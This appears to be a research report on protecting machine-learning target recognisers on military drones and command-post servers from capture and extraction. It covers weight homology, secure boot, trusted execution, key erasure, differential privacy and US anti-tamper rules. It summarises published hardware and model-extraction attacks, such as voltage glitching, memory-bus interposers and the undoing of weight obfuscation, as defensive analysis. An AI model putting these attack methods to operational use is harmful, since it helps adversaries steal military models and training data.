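Keeping the name of a public base model secret achieves little, because an analyst can compare the recovered weights with those of every likely candidate. If fine-tuning changed the weights by 0.44 percent, their correlation with the right base model's weights would be above 0.999, even after 8-bit rounding. Weights from unrelated networks would normally show almost no correlation. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) addresses the same problem for language models.

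As a defence, an army could train its own base model from scratch and keep it secret, if it could afford to. Brzozowski and colleagues tested a language model with 32 billion weights, which scored 1.8 out of 5 for recovered facts when they ignored the base model and 4.4 when they used it with better settings. A much smaller model still scored 3.7 without its base model. Secretly adapting a public model in two stages is a weaker defence. Minder and colleagues' agent did about as well when they compared some of their models with an earlier public ancestor instead of the immediate one.

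An enemy who captures two versions of a recogniser can also subtract one from the other without knowing the base model. If the developers made the second version by training the first on new images, the difference comes from those images. If they trained both versions separately from the same base, the difference combines the effects of both training runs. The versions in *Altair-Nidhogg* were 6.5 to 7.8 apart, slightly further than the first had moved from the base.

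Developers can merge an adapter into the base model before installing it by adding the adapter's update *BA* to the base weights *W*, so that no separate adapter file exists. An analyst who has *W* can subtract it from the merged weights to recover *BA*, apart from rounding errors. The low rank of the difference would also suggest that the developers had used an adapter. Merging therefore protects the adapter only when the base model is secret or the rounding is coarse.

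**Retraining more layers** takes the model outside the conditions under which Oz and colleagues reconstructed training images, but nobody has shown that it prevents reconstruction. It also gives a tampered base model more weights in which to store images, since frozen weights can't record anything. Freezing a trusted public model and training a single small layer on top may be safer against both attacks. With 768 inputs and 12 classes, that layer has only 9,216 weights, not counting biases. Accuracy could be lower, especially if the base model was trained on daylight photographs and the drone has a thermal camera.

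**Removing duplicates and adding other data.** Repetition gives a model more chances to memorise a record. The documents used to train Brzozowski and colleagues' models often mentioned an invented expert, Dr Elena Rodriguez, because the AI model that wrote them kept reusing the name. In four of the five sets, she appeared in 25 to 56 percent of the documents and at a roughly similar rate in the recovered text. But rare details can leak too. In the fifth set, she appeared in only 0.5 percent of the documents but in 49 percent of the recovered texts.

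Consecutive drone frames of the same tank are nearly duplicates, so keeping only a few would probably reduce the risk with little downside. Minder and colleagues also found that mixing unrelated text into the training data hid the purpose of fine-tuning. When half the data was unrelated, their agent could no longer identify the purpose reliably, but some models learned the intended material less well. For a recogniser, the equivalent would be mixing public pictures into the secret set. That might hide the set's overall character, but it would not necessarily protect an unusual image, such as the only picture of a prototype.

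## Which protections still work when the enemy holds the device?

A drone that finds targets by itself has to decrypt its model without outside help, so the key, or whatever the computer uses to derive it, is usually on board when the drone comes down. The enemy may only need to switch the computer on to load a decrypted copy of the model into memory. Protections can still make that copy hard to reach, or destroy the key before the enemy can use it.

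### Encrypted storage and verified start-up

Nvidia's Jetson boards support disk encryption. According to Nvidia's *Disk Encryption Concepts*, the disk unlocks in these steps:

1. A protected part of the processor combines a stored secret with the chip's own identity number to derive a key for that device.
2. From this key and the disk's identity number, it derives a passphrase.
3. The start-up software uses the passphrase to unlock the disk.
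4. The protected part refuses to give out the passphrase again until the next restart.

Disk encryption can work without anyone typing anything, and it stops an enemy who removes the disk from reading it on another computer. But Nvidia warns that it doesn't help if an attacker takes over a program on the running device or steals a login.

Encryption adds no weight and slows the Jetson only slightly, because the Jetson has dedicated circuits for it, but it complicates manufacturing. Nvidia's *Disk Encryption*, an older guide, tells makers who want a different encrypted disk image for each device to generate the images one at a time on a secure machine. The guide also prints sample keys and says they are only for testing. A drone maker in a hurry might leave them in place, and the enemy could look them up in the guide.

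The Jetson's first start-up programs can't read encrypted files, so part of the disk stays unencrypted. An enemy could replace the files there with software that asks for the passphrase and records it. Verified start-up is meant to prevent this by having each program check the digital signature of the next before running it, beginning with code built into the chip. This has almost no effect on performance in flight, but the maker has to burn its own keys permanently into every chip.

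In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues defeated verified start-up on the Jetson TX2, an older board. A very brief drop in supply voltage can make a processor skip an instruction, such as a security check. With cheap equipment, the team gained control of the earliest start-up stage and extracted keys that decrypt later stages. Nvidia confirmed the weakness and told them that all its newer chips of this type had countermeasures.

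A newer attack works on the Jetson Orin without tampering with the voltage. Kaiser's *Security Advisory* describes a flaw that the security company ONEKEY found in May 2026 in Nvidia's own start-up software. The flaw gave anyone holding the device the disk-encryption key, and because Nvidia had signed the software, the signature checks still passed. By the time ONEKEY published the flaw in September, Nvidia had fixed most of the affected versions. NIST's *CVE-2026-24154* (2026) records another flaw that required physical access to the same families of boards, and the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) had warned of one that let someone holding an Orin load untrusted code.

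Software updates protect only the drones their owner still has. A drone lost in April 2026 still runs the software it had then, and the captor can keep it until somebody publishes a flaw in that software.

### Keys from a chip's physical variation

Some chips can compute a key each time they start instead of storing one. Tiny manufacturing differences make many memory cells tend to start up as either 0 or 1, in a pattern unique to each chip, and the processor computes the key from this pattern. An enemy who examines the switched-off chip finds no key, and can't read the drone's storage with a different processor.

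The pattern varies slightly from one start to the next. If each cell has a 5 percent chance of starting with the wrong value, a 128-bit key taken directly from 128 cells would be right only about once in 700 starts. Spreading each bit over 15 cells and taking a majority vote would reduce failures to about one start in 43,000, but would need 1,920 cells. Extreme temperatures and ageing can make the cells less reliable.

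The chip also rebuilds the key for anyone who switches it on, so it still needs verified start-up to keep out hostile software. Nayan and colleagues list this technique among the hardware protections for models, but there seem to be no public tests of it on a military drone.

### Trusted execution environments and split models

If the whole model ran inside a trusted execution environment (an isolated part of the processor), an enemy who took over the main operating system would still have only black-box access.

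Running a whole model this way can make it 50 times slower, according to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023). A recogniser that normally handles 30 frames a second would then process one every 1.7 seconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 33 metres.

Developers have therefore tried to protect only part of the model and run the rest on the graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues tested five such schemes on image classifiers. Their attacker started with a public base model, copied in the exposed weights, and trained the result on the original model's outputs for a few images. The attacker then used this copy to guess which images were in the training data. The table shows averages over 12 combinations of network and dataset.

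| What the trusted environment protects | Accuracy of the attacker's copy | Correct membership guesses (50% is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% | 70% |
| The last layer | 78% | 64% |
| The first four layers | 79% | 67% |
| The largest 1% of weights | 76% | 62% |
| A random 20% of layers | 73% | 58% |
| The steps between weight layers, with the exposed weights disguised | 78% | 70% |
| Small added networks, the only parts trained on private data | 29% | 50% |
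| The whole model | 24% | 50% |

The five partial schemes failed because fine-tuning had changed weights throughout the network, so the exposed layers also held some of what the model had learned from private data. Protecting more layers helps, but it is hard to predict how many are enough. One network needed all of its computation shielded to match the security of full protection on two datasets, but only 39 percent on two others.

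Zhang and colleagues' own design, in the second-to-last row, freezes a public base model and trains only small additional networks on the private data, so the exposed weights are all public. It was as accurate as an ordinary model and needed less than a tenth as much protected computation as the earlier schemes. Nobody seems to have tested it on thermal images.

The 24 percent figure for full protection understates the risk for a captured drone, because Zhang and colleagues allowed the attacker fewer than one query per 100 training images. Someone who holds the device can make hundreds of thousands of queries and train a much better copy by distillation.

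A related approach disguises the exposed weights. The trusted environment gives the graphics processor a scrambled weight matrix and corrects the result afterwards. Adding random noise to every weight would hide them well, but removing its effect would take as much calculation as running the layer. Designers therefore use methods that need less calculation, such as shuffling the matrix's columns and multiplying each by a secret number.

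Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found a weakness common to several of these schemes. If one column of the secret matrix is (1, 2) and the disguise multiplies it by 5, the result, (5, 10), still points in the same direction. If the corresponding column in the public base model is (1.1, 1.9), it points almost the same way, so an attacker can match the two and undo the shuffling. Their attack produced accurate copies of models, including an image model, in tests against schemes from leading 2025 conferences. The attacker needed the public base model and a set of labelled examples less than 1 percent the size of the original training set.

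*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks ArrowCloak, one of the same schemes, in a different way. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports weaknesses in schemes that hide data with noise prepared in advance. Zhou and colleagues also designed a stronger disguise, which on average reduced the attacker to black-box results. They tested it only against their existing attack and don't claim it is secure in general.

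The smallest chips support fewer protections. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a survey of AI on microcontrollers, which found that disguising the computation was too demanding for these chips, but that verified start-up and locks against reading their memory were practical.

### The 2025 attacks on server hardware

*YAVIN* (2026) explains that data travelling between a processor and its memory chips is exposed to anyone who can probe the connections. Many server processors therefore encrypt it. In 2025, researchers got past this encryption with two cheap devices. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes them as fitting between the memory modules and their slots.

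In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built equipment for under $1,000 that records encrypted data as it travels to and from memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack works because the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted value. By watching which values recur, the team worked out secret keys on current Intel and AMD servers. One of these keys lets an Intel server prove to a remote user that its protection is active. The team used it to pass Nvidia's equivalent check while running programs without any protection.

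The other device, Battering RAM, cost less than 50 euros. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped build it, says that it gives access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers and leaves no trace. SecurityWeek reports that it works only with an older type of memory, DDR4.

The manufacturers don't regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that its protection doesn't cover such physical attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. That position may be reasonable for a guarded data centre, but a captured computer is exposed to exactly the attacks they exclude. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using software alone to extract the secret from which an AMD server processor derives its keys, so physical access isn't always necessary.

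These attacks apply to a captured server at a command post, such as one running a language model fine-tuned on intelligence reports. They don't transfer directly to a drone with a Jetson computer. The Jetson's memory chips are soldered to the board, so there is no slot for the attacker's device, and its trusted environment differs from Intel's and AMD's in design. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent attack on a Jetson. A well-equipped laboratory might still tap the memory connections and, if the board doesn't encrypt the data, read the weights directly.

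Small models may be easier to protect from this kind of attack. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up stronger memory encryption when it raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The older encryption produced a different encrypted value with every write, and *TEE Anchor* notes that it resisted these attacks. The 25-megabyte example recogniser would fit easily within the old limit, so a chip designer could use the stronger encryption for it.

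### Tamper sensors and erasure

Tamper sensors detect someone opening or drilling into a case and can trigger erasure of the keys. They need a power source that survives a crash, which adds weight, and vibration may set them off. An enemy with several identical drones can sacrifice one to locate the sensors.

Erasing an encrypted drive's key leaves the captor unable to read the data, and is much faster than erasing the data itself. Overwriting a 100-gigabyte drive at 500 megabytes a second takes more than three minutes, while erasing a 256-bit key, which is only 32 bytes, takes a fraction of a second.

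Deciding when to erase the key is the harder problem. The drone may fail to erase it after a crash, or may erase it during a mission and lose the ability to recognise targets.

| Trigger | May fail to erase if | May erase by mistake if |
|---|---|---|
| Hard impact | The drone lands softly or in a net | A nearby explosion jolts it |
| Loss of the operator's signal | The computer loses power first | The enemy jams the link |
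| Time limit | The captor acts before time runs out | Wind or a detour lengthens the flight |
| Leaving the planned area | The drone comes down inside it | The enemy transmits false satellite-navigation signals |
| Opened case | The captor gets around the sensor | A technician repairs the drone |

Let *p* be the probability that the enemy is about to get the drone, *L* the cost of a leak and *M* the cost of a mission ruined by mistaken erasure. If erasure reliably prevents the leak, it is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*M*, or

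*p* > *M* / (*M* + *L*)

If a leak is 99 times as bad as a failed mission, the drone should erase its key when *p* is above 1 percent. A trigger that sensitive could let the enemy disable drones easily. If losing the signal is enough to erase the key, any jammer along the front can stop the recogniser from working.

The harm from a leak also depends on what the enemy has recovered from other drones. Once the enemy has read a shared model from one wreck, erasing it from the next no longer protects it. For a 95 percent chance that 300 lost drones all erase the model, erasure can fail no more than about once in 5,850 losses. Routes and other secrets that differ between drones are easier to protect, because each successful erasure protects that drone's secrets even if erasure fails on others.

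A simpler method is to keep the key only in working memory. The crew loads it before launch, and it disappears soon after the power fails, with no sensor or decision needed. However, a momentary power cut in flight also disables the model, and a drone that lands with its battery intact may still hold the key when the enemy finds it.

The key should be long and random. If the computer derives it from a four-digit PIN and doesn't limit attempts, a captor trying ten PINs a second would get through all 10,000 in 17 minutes. None of this stops an export customer, who needs a working key to use the product.

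### Leaving information out

The most dependable protection is to leave the information off the drone. The example recogniser has 12 classes, but a drone sent to find artillery may need only a few of them. The developers would have to train a new model from the base model, using only images of the classes they need. Deleting the other outputs from the existing model isn't enough, because its earlier layers still hold what they learned from all 12 classes.

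Removing classes can be dangerous, though. If a drone uses one class to recognize and avoid its owner's artillery, it might attack that artillery once the class is removed.

Developers could also train a separate model for each region or season, so that a captured drone exposes only part of the image collection. Each model needs its own testing, and crews might install the wrong one. An enemy who captures several models can compare them to see what changed.

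Loading only the map images near the drone's route exposes far fewer images, but the shape of the strip they cover shows where the drone was going. A strip extending 5 kilometres on either side of a 500-kilometre route covers 5,000 square kilometres, or 2 percent of a square 500 kilometres across. If the images are public, the owner may do better to load the whole square and hide the route. The strip is probably safer if the images come from a secret satellite, and the drone could delete each image after passing over the area.

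For exports, a seller can issue keys that expire after, for example, a month. This would let the seller cut off a customer who changed sides and limit how long a stolen unit worked. The device needs a clock that its holder can't turn back, and if new keys arrive late, friendly soldiers could be left with weapons that don't work. Expiry also can't undo copying done while the key was valid.

### Are cheap drones worth protecting?

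Cheap drones may not be worth protecting against tampering. The Carnegie Endowment reports that one Ukrainian company's AI guidance module costs $300, that most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000, and that AI innovation cycles last only weeks. Its study doesn't discuss anti-tamper measures, but a hypothetical $30 tamper-resistant case would add 10 percent to the price of the module, or $45 million across 1.5 million drones. Small drones also have little spare weight or power, and the owner might already have replaced a model by the time the enemy copied it.

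Curtiss-Wright's *The Hidden Risk of Attritable Systems*, by contrast, argues that an army can accept losing the drone but not the sensor recordings, targeting data and routes on board. Curtiss-Wright sells encrypted storage, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The argument is still good for information that stays useful after the model is out of date, such as a sensor's limits or a secret training image.

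The two sides are partly talking about different things: the model and the data behind it. Suppose a model loses half its value every month, while a fact about a sensor or a secret image loses half its value every five years. If protection delays the enemy by three months, the model will lose 88 percent of its value in that time, but the fact or image will lose only about 3 percent. A delay may therefore be enough to protect the model, but not the data.

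A cheap drone can also carry a valuable recogniser. If an army installs the same one on a $1,000 drone and a $10 million aircraft, the enemy will try to copy it from the drone.

For most cheap drones, it seems sensible to switch on the encryption and verified start-up that the chip already supports, and to delete files that the drone doesn't need. Elaborate tamper sensors are harder to justify. Developers can avoid much of the remaining risk by training these models on images that would do little harm if exposed, as ZIR's makers did with open-source data.

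## Can training limit what the weights give away?

Protections on the device no longer help once an enemy has read the weights. Developers who have to train on secret images can, however, choose a training method beforehand that makes the weights reveal less. The best-understood method is differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one record on the weights. It can protect a single photograph, but it gives weaker protection to a vehicle's signature, which usually appears in hundreds or thousands of photographs.

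### What differential privacy guarantees

Training involves random choices, so a training method M applied to a dataset D could produce many different models, each with some probability. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one has an extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair, whichever of the two has the extra record, and for every set S of possible models,

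Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, one record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. If both are zero, no record has any effect, so the model learns nothing from the data.

δ is a small allowance for failure. Near and Darais (2023) point out in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for NIST, that if δ were larger than one divided by the number of records, a method could publish one random record in full and still qualify as differentially private. For the example recogniser's 20,000 images, that threshold is 0.00005, and developers would typically set δ to 0.00001.

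The guarantee holds regardless of what else the enemy knows or how much computing power it has. It also covers anything the enemy later computes from the model, so subtracting the base model's weights or running a better inversion attack can't get around it.

### Clipping, noise and accounting

The usual training method is called DP-SGD. At each step, the training program:

1. picks images at random, giving each the same chance of selection;
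2. computes a separate gradient for each image, which gives the change that image calls for in every weight;
3. shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C to length C, which is called clipping;
4. adds up the gradients, then adds random noise to each weight's total, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σC;
5. divides by the expected number of images and updates the weights.

Suppose a model has two weights and C is 1. One image's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the program shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A second image's gradient is (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5, so the program leaves it unchanged. The sum is (0.9, 0.4), and noise might turn it into (0.2, 1.1). No image can move the sum by more than 1, so noise of about that size makes it hard to tell whether a particular image was included.

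Each training step leaks a little, and developers have to track the total. The simplest way is to add up the values of ε, so ten steps at 0.1 make 1. Software called a privacy accountant calculates much lower totals by taking the random selection and the shape of the noise into account. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of 2,000 steps with a total ε of 8, in which σ was 9.4 and each step used about a third of 50,000 photographs.

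### The limit on an attacker

The limit on membership inference follows directly from the definition. Let S be the set of models that would lead the attacker to say "this record was in the training data". If the record was there, the probability of landing in S is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). Therefore

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

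At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, an ε of 1 limits the attacker to finding about 0.27 percent of members. At ε = 8, the limit is 2,981 times the false-positive rate, or 298 percent, which is meaningless. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) gives a second limit by applying the definition of differential privacy to the attacker's "no" answers, but at ε = 8 it still allows the attacker to find more than 99.9 percent of members.

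That calculation is too pessimistic for DP-SGD because a single pair of ε and δ only partly describes the method. The same training run satisfies a different δ for every ε, and combining all these pairs gives a tighter limit. Gomez and colleagues found that one number, μ, summarises the combined limit almost perfectly for many DP-SGD runs. Telling whether a record was in the training data is then at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves, with centres μ standard deviations apart, a single measurement came from.

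This table uses their conversion from ε to μ, with δ at 0.00001.

| ε | μ | Most members an attack can find, from ε and δ alone | Most it can find, from μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 1.67 | over 99.9% | 7.8% |

*All at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.*

Even the tighter limit at ε = 8 is weak. The likelihood-ratio attack described earlier found 8.4 percent of members on a model with no differential privacy, and only 0.5 percent on one trained carefully from a public base model. But those figures are averages over ordinary images, while differential privacy also covers the most unusual image in the set.

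Two values of ε are comparable only if δ is the same. Kulynych's *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning* gives the example of a method with ε = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁵ that is less private than one with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁹. A buyer comparing two suppliers should therefore ask both for μ, the single parameter of Gaussian differential privacy.

### Why measured leakage is often lower

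Attacks on models trained this way often reveal much less than the privacy proof allows. One reason is that the proof assumes a very powerful attacker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) explains that the standard analysis of DP-SGD lets the attacker see the model after every training step. Someone with a captured drone sees only the final model. The proof also has to hold for the most exposed record in the worst possible dataset.

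Relying on this gap would be risky. According to *Beyond Membership* (2025), the first tests in 2019 found leakage far below the limit, but by 2021 researchers had nearly reached it with specially constructed datasets and a stronger attacker. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests can now show leakage within about 30 percent of the proven ε in a range of settings. Some tests come similarly close when the attacker sees only the final model.

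Modi and colleagues also added a filter to DP-SGD that drops suspicious-looking records during training. The filter left the proven ε unchanged and had little effect on accuracy, but measured leakage fell almost to zero. They accept that current tests may simply be missing some leakage. Measured leakage can also differ between two models with the same guarantee, depending on training settings such as the step size, according to work cited in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025).

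### What it costs in accuracy

Noise hurts large models most, because the program adds it to every weight. The noise for a model with *d* weights has a total length of about σC√*d*. The example recogniser has 25 million weights, so its noise has a length of about 5,000σC, while the clipped gradients of 1,000 images add up to at most 1,000C. If the developers freeze the public base model and train only a last layer of 9,216 weights, the noise shrinks to about 96σC.

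Starting from a public model greatly improves accuracy on ordinary photographs. In results that Gomez and colleagues reproduce, models trained from scratch to sort small photographs into ten classes were 56.8 percent accurate at ε = 1 and 81.4 percent at ε = 8. Models first trained on public photographs reached 94.7 and 96.7 percent. On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs, *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) puts the best reported accuracy from scratch at 39.2 percent, even at ε = 8.

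*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 82.96 percent accuracy on the ten-class photographs at ε = 1 for a model trained from scratch. But its privacy guarantee covers the pictures, not their labels, and in a military dataset the label "new missile launcher" may be the secret.

Thermal images don't look much like public photographs, so medical images are probably a better guide. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) retrained a public model on two medical image collections. The scores are AUCs, where 50 percent is chance.

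| Private images | Number of images | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | 35,126 | 69.3% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 83.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | 78.5% | 79.4% | 82.6% | 87.6% |

The retina collection is closest in size to the example's 20,000 images. At ε = 1, which gives a strong guarantee, the model lost about 14 points. Training only a last layer was no better there, despite the smaller noise. It scored 67.7 percent at ε = 1 and 69.1 percent at ε = 8. Other researchers did better on the X-rays, reaching 86.3 percent at ε = 1 after starting from a larger public collection. Mokhtari and colleagues also found that techniques that reliably helped on ordinary photographs often didn't help on medical ones. Nobody seems to have published equivalent results for a thermal target recogniser.

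The main example among language models is Google's VaultGemma, which has a billion weights. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes training it from scratch with differential privacy, at an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. When the team prompted it with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, it never continued with the original text, exactly or approximately. Earlier Gemma models trained without differential privacy all reproduced training text at a detectable rate.

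VaultGemma answered 11.2 percent of questions correctly on a trivia test, while Gemma 3, a model of similar size without its privacy guarantee, answered 39.8 percent. On easy science questions, they scored 51.8 and 71.3 percent. Google's team considers VaultGemma about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Some of the gap may come from VaultGemma's older training recipe. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also gave it a lower score for factual accuracy on AI topics, 43.2 percent against Gemma 3's 51.9 percent. Factual errors would matter in a model that summarises intelligence reports.

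### Secrets that span many records

Near and Darais advise anyone evaluating a guarantee to check what counts as one record, which they consider in many ways more important than ε. They suggest writing down two situations that an attacker would want to tell apart. If the corresponding datasets differ by more than one record, the stated ε doesn't apply to the secret of which situation is real. Video is especially difficult because a record could be a minute or an hour of footage, and the same subject may appear in many records. NIST published the final guidelines in March 2025, after making the draft's language more precise.

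The guarantee weakens quickly for groups of records. If two datasets differ by *k* records, applying the definition *k* times changes e^ε to e^(*k*ε) and increases δ, while the corresponding μ becomes *k*μ. The table shows how a guarantee of ε = 1 per image weakens when an enemy wants to know whether a whole group of images was in the training data.

| Images in the group | Highest true-positive rate, from ε and δ alone | Highest true-positive rate, from μ |
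|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.54% |
| 5 | 15% | 4.1% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 35% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99% |

*All at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.*

Each class in the example has about 1,700 images. VaultGemma has a similar limitation because its training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record.

Developers could define all the images of one vehicle type as a single record, but a strong guarantee would stop the model from learning the vehicle. Suppose 95 percent of training runs produce a model that recognises the vehicle when its images are in the dataset, and 1 percent do when they aren't. If S is the set of models that recognise the vehicle, and we ignore δ, the definition requires 0.95 ≤ e^ε × 0.01, so ε must be at least about 4.6. If training almost never produces such a model without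 those images, ε must be higher still. No training method can avoid this, because an enemy can test whether the model recognises the vehicle.

A sensor's traits, such as its resolution or a fixed pattern of faulty pixels, may appear in every image, leaving no comparable dataset without them. Differential privacy also does little against property inference, because training sets with 50 and 20 percent night images differ in 6,000 of the example's 20,000 images.

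Treating each reconnaissance flight as one record is more promising. It would address the earlier case of an army testing whether an enemy had trained on its intercepted video, since the army has hundreds of frames from each flight. The developers could keep at most 50 frames per flight and clip their combined gradient. But if the 20,000 images came from 400 flights, the training set would have only 400 records, and accuracy would probably fall severely.

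### Synthetic images and student models

Developers can train the recogniser on artificial images instead. Near and Darais warn that synthetic data is open to attack if it comes from a generator trained on secret records without differential privacy. If the generator is trained with differential privacy, the guarantee also covers every image it makes. But they found that such generators often failed to preserve even basic statistics, at least for tabular data.

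Physics software can produce thermal images for training from a vehicle's shape, materials and engine temperature. Images made from public inputs contain no secrets, though they may be less realistic. If the inputs come from secret measurements, no real photograph can leak, but an accurate image of the heat pattern still reveals the vehicle's thermal signature.

The owner can also distil its own model. It trains a teacher model on secret images, uses the teacher to label unclassified images, and trains a student model for the drone only on those labelled images. Because the student never processes a secret image, near-copies of the secret images should be much harder to recover from its weights. However, the distillation experiments described earlier show that a model's answers can transfer much of its ability, which for a target recogniser includes information about what vehicles look like.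 There may also be no unclassified images of a secret vehicle for the teacher to label.

PATE, which Modi and colleagues list as an alternative to DP-SGD, adds a formal guarantee to this approach. The owner could split the 20,000 images into 100 groups, train a teacher on each, and have the teachers vote on a label for every unclassified image, with random noise added to the vote counts. One secret image can change only one teacher's vote. A vehicle with 1,700 images would appear in nearly every group, though, so PATE wouldn't hide its signature either.

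### Merging classes and removing data

If the model has separate outputs for a secret prototype and for ordinary tanks, the developers can replace both with "armoured vehicle" and retrain. The class list then no longer shows that the owner knows about the prototype. The weights might still reveal it, because networks also learn distinctions that their task doesn't require. Jegorova and colleagues cite research showing that censoring unnecessary attributes doesn't prevent this. An analyst with pictures of both vehicles could check whether the model's internal values separate them unusually well. Merging is still worthwhile when the drone would treat both vehicles the same way, because it has little downside and gives less information to an attacker who can only query the model.

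Unlearning is the removal of data from a trained model, usually by adjusting the weights to reduce the influence of chosen records. Jegorova and colleagues cite work that detected a memorised feature even when it came from a single training image, and report that unlearning didn't offer protection. Unlearning can even draw attention to the removed data if an enemy captures drones with the model from before and after the removal and compares their weights.

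The reliable way to remove an image is to retrain from the public base model without it. That takes a lot of compute for a large language model but should take much less for a small recogniser, so its developers have little reason to use a shortcut. They would also have to discard any student model or synthetic images made from the old version. Even then, the new model will still hold the vehicle's signature if other pictures of it remain in the training set.

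## Which rules decide what must be protected before loss or export?

In the United States, the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) requires weapons programmes to look for critical program information (CPI), which means elements of a system whose compromise would undermine military advantage. If a programme finds any, the department's anti-tamper rules apply. These rules mainly protect technology, but the most sensitive thing in a target recogniser may be what its weights reveal about the secret images used to train it. Classification rules protect those images, but there seems to be no public official statement on how they apply to the weights.

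### Identify, assess, protect

The Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015) defines CPI as elements of a US capability that contribute to "the warfighters' technical advantage" and whose compromise would undermine US military preeminence. It gives software algorithms and specific hardware as examples. The Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the department's buyers and engineers, sets out the process in three steps in DAU's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*:

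1. **Identify.** The programme breaks the system down into the smallest parts it can and looks for any that exceed a set performance threshold. It also searches a secret database for similar technology that other programmes have listed as CPI.
2. **Assess.** For each item, the programme combines the consequence of compromise, the exposure and the threat.
3. **Protect.** The programme chooses measures in proportion to the risk, and a senior official approves them.

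Consequence covers the damage to US military advantage and the time and money needed to regain it. Exposure covers battlefield loss and export. Threat is the Defense Intelligence Agency's assessment of how interested and skilled foreign adversaries are.

According to DAU, programmes should assume export-level exposure, the highest level, by default. Even if the army plans to keep a drone in American hands, its designers should therefore start by assuming that an adversary may get one. When exposure is set at the highest level, much of the difference between programmes comes from consequence. Woods (2023), the Pentagon's anti-tamper director, explained in *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification Update* that consequence determines how much anti-tamper protection an item receives.

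The example recogniser could rate fairly low on consequence if its developers can train a better replacement within weeks. A new way of recognising vehicles under camouflage would rate much higher if it took years to develop and no other country had it.

The process also covers cases where a cheap drone and an expensive aircraft carry the same recogniser. A programme that inherits CPI from another has to reassess the consequence and exposure for its own system. DAU describes the goal as a common level of risk across the programmes, which doesn't require identical protections. The aircraft programme would therefore have to consider whether the drone exposed the recogniser they share.

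### The anti-tamper directive

The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (Directive 5200.47E, 2015) defines anti-tamper as systems engineering "intended to prevent or delay exploitation of CPI" (critical program information) in both domestic and export versions of US defence systems. Its stated aims are to impede countermeasures, unintended transfer of technology, and alteration of a system through reverse engineering. An enemy who used a copied recogniser to design camouflage would be developing a countermeasure. Preventing an enemy from learning that a particular photograph was in the training set fits none of the three aims very well.

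The directive covers the following, as long as the system contains CPI:

- research and testing programmes, and equipment bought for urgent operational needs
- sales by the US government to foreign governments, and direct sales by companies
- cooperative programmes with other countries, transfers of surplus equipment and any other exports

The Secretary of the Air Force manages anti-tamper for the whole Department of Defense and must confirm that a system with critical program information (CPI) meets the requirements before export. The policy calls for cost-effective protections based on risk, and includes anti-tamper only "when warranted". The directive also assigns duties for evaluating the protections.

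Woods says officials may identify CPI when the programme reviews its own system during development, or in further reviews that may follow when a foreign government asks to buy it. At that later stage, the State and Commerce Departments or the Pentagon's technology-release process can attach conditions to the sale, so a part can face export restrictions without being CPI. Woods's example is a thermal camera that records 30 frames a second, which may be restricted for some countries but isn't CPI by default.

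Neither document had been replaced by late summer 2026. The Department of War's public list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still included the 2015 anti-tamper directive in August, and its list of instructions still included the 2015 instruction on CPI in September. The latest amendments to both, from late 2020, only updated the names or responsibilities of offices.

The department has known for some time that the rules need work. Woods reported in 2023 that more than 100 departmental documents used the term CPI and defined it in several ways. The instruction also did not assign anyone to check whether an item should still count as CPI, or to remove it from the list. This matters for AI because a recogniser that was exceptional two years ago may now be ordinary.

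### The example recogniser, part by part

Much of what a captor would find on a drone is not CPI. DAU's exclusions include operational information (such as waypoints and target locations), unmodified commercial products, cryptographic solutions, vulnerabilities and weaknesses. Woods also excludes designs and system performance, and says that user and sensor data is not CPI but may be classified.

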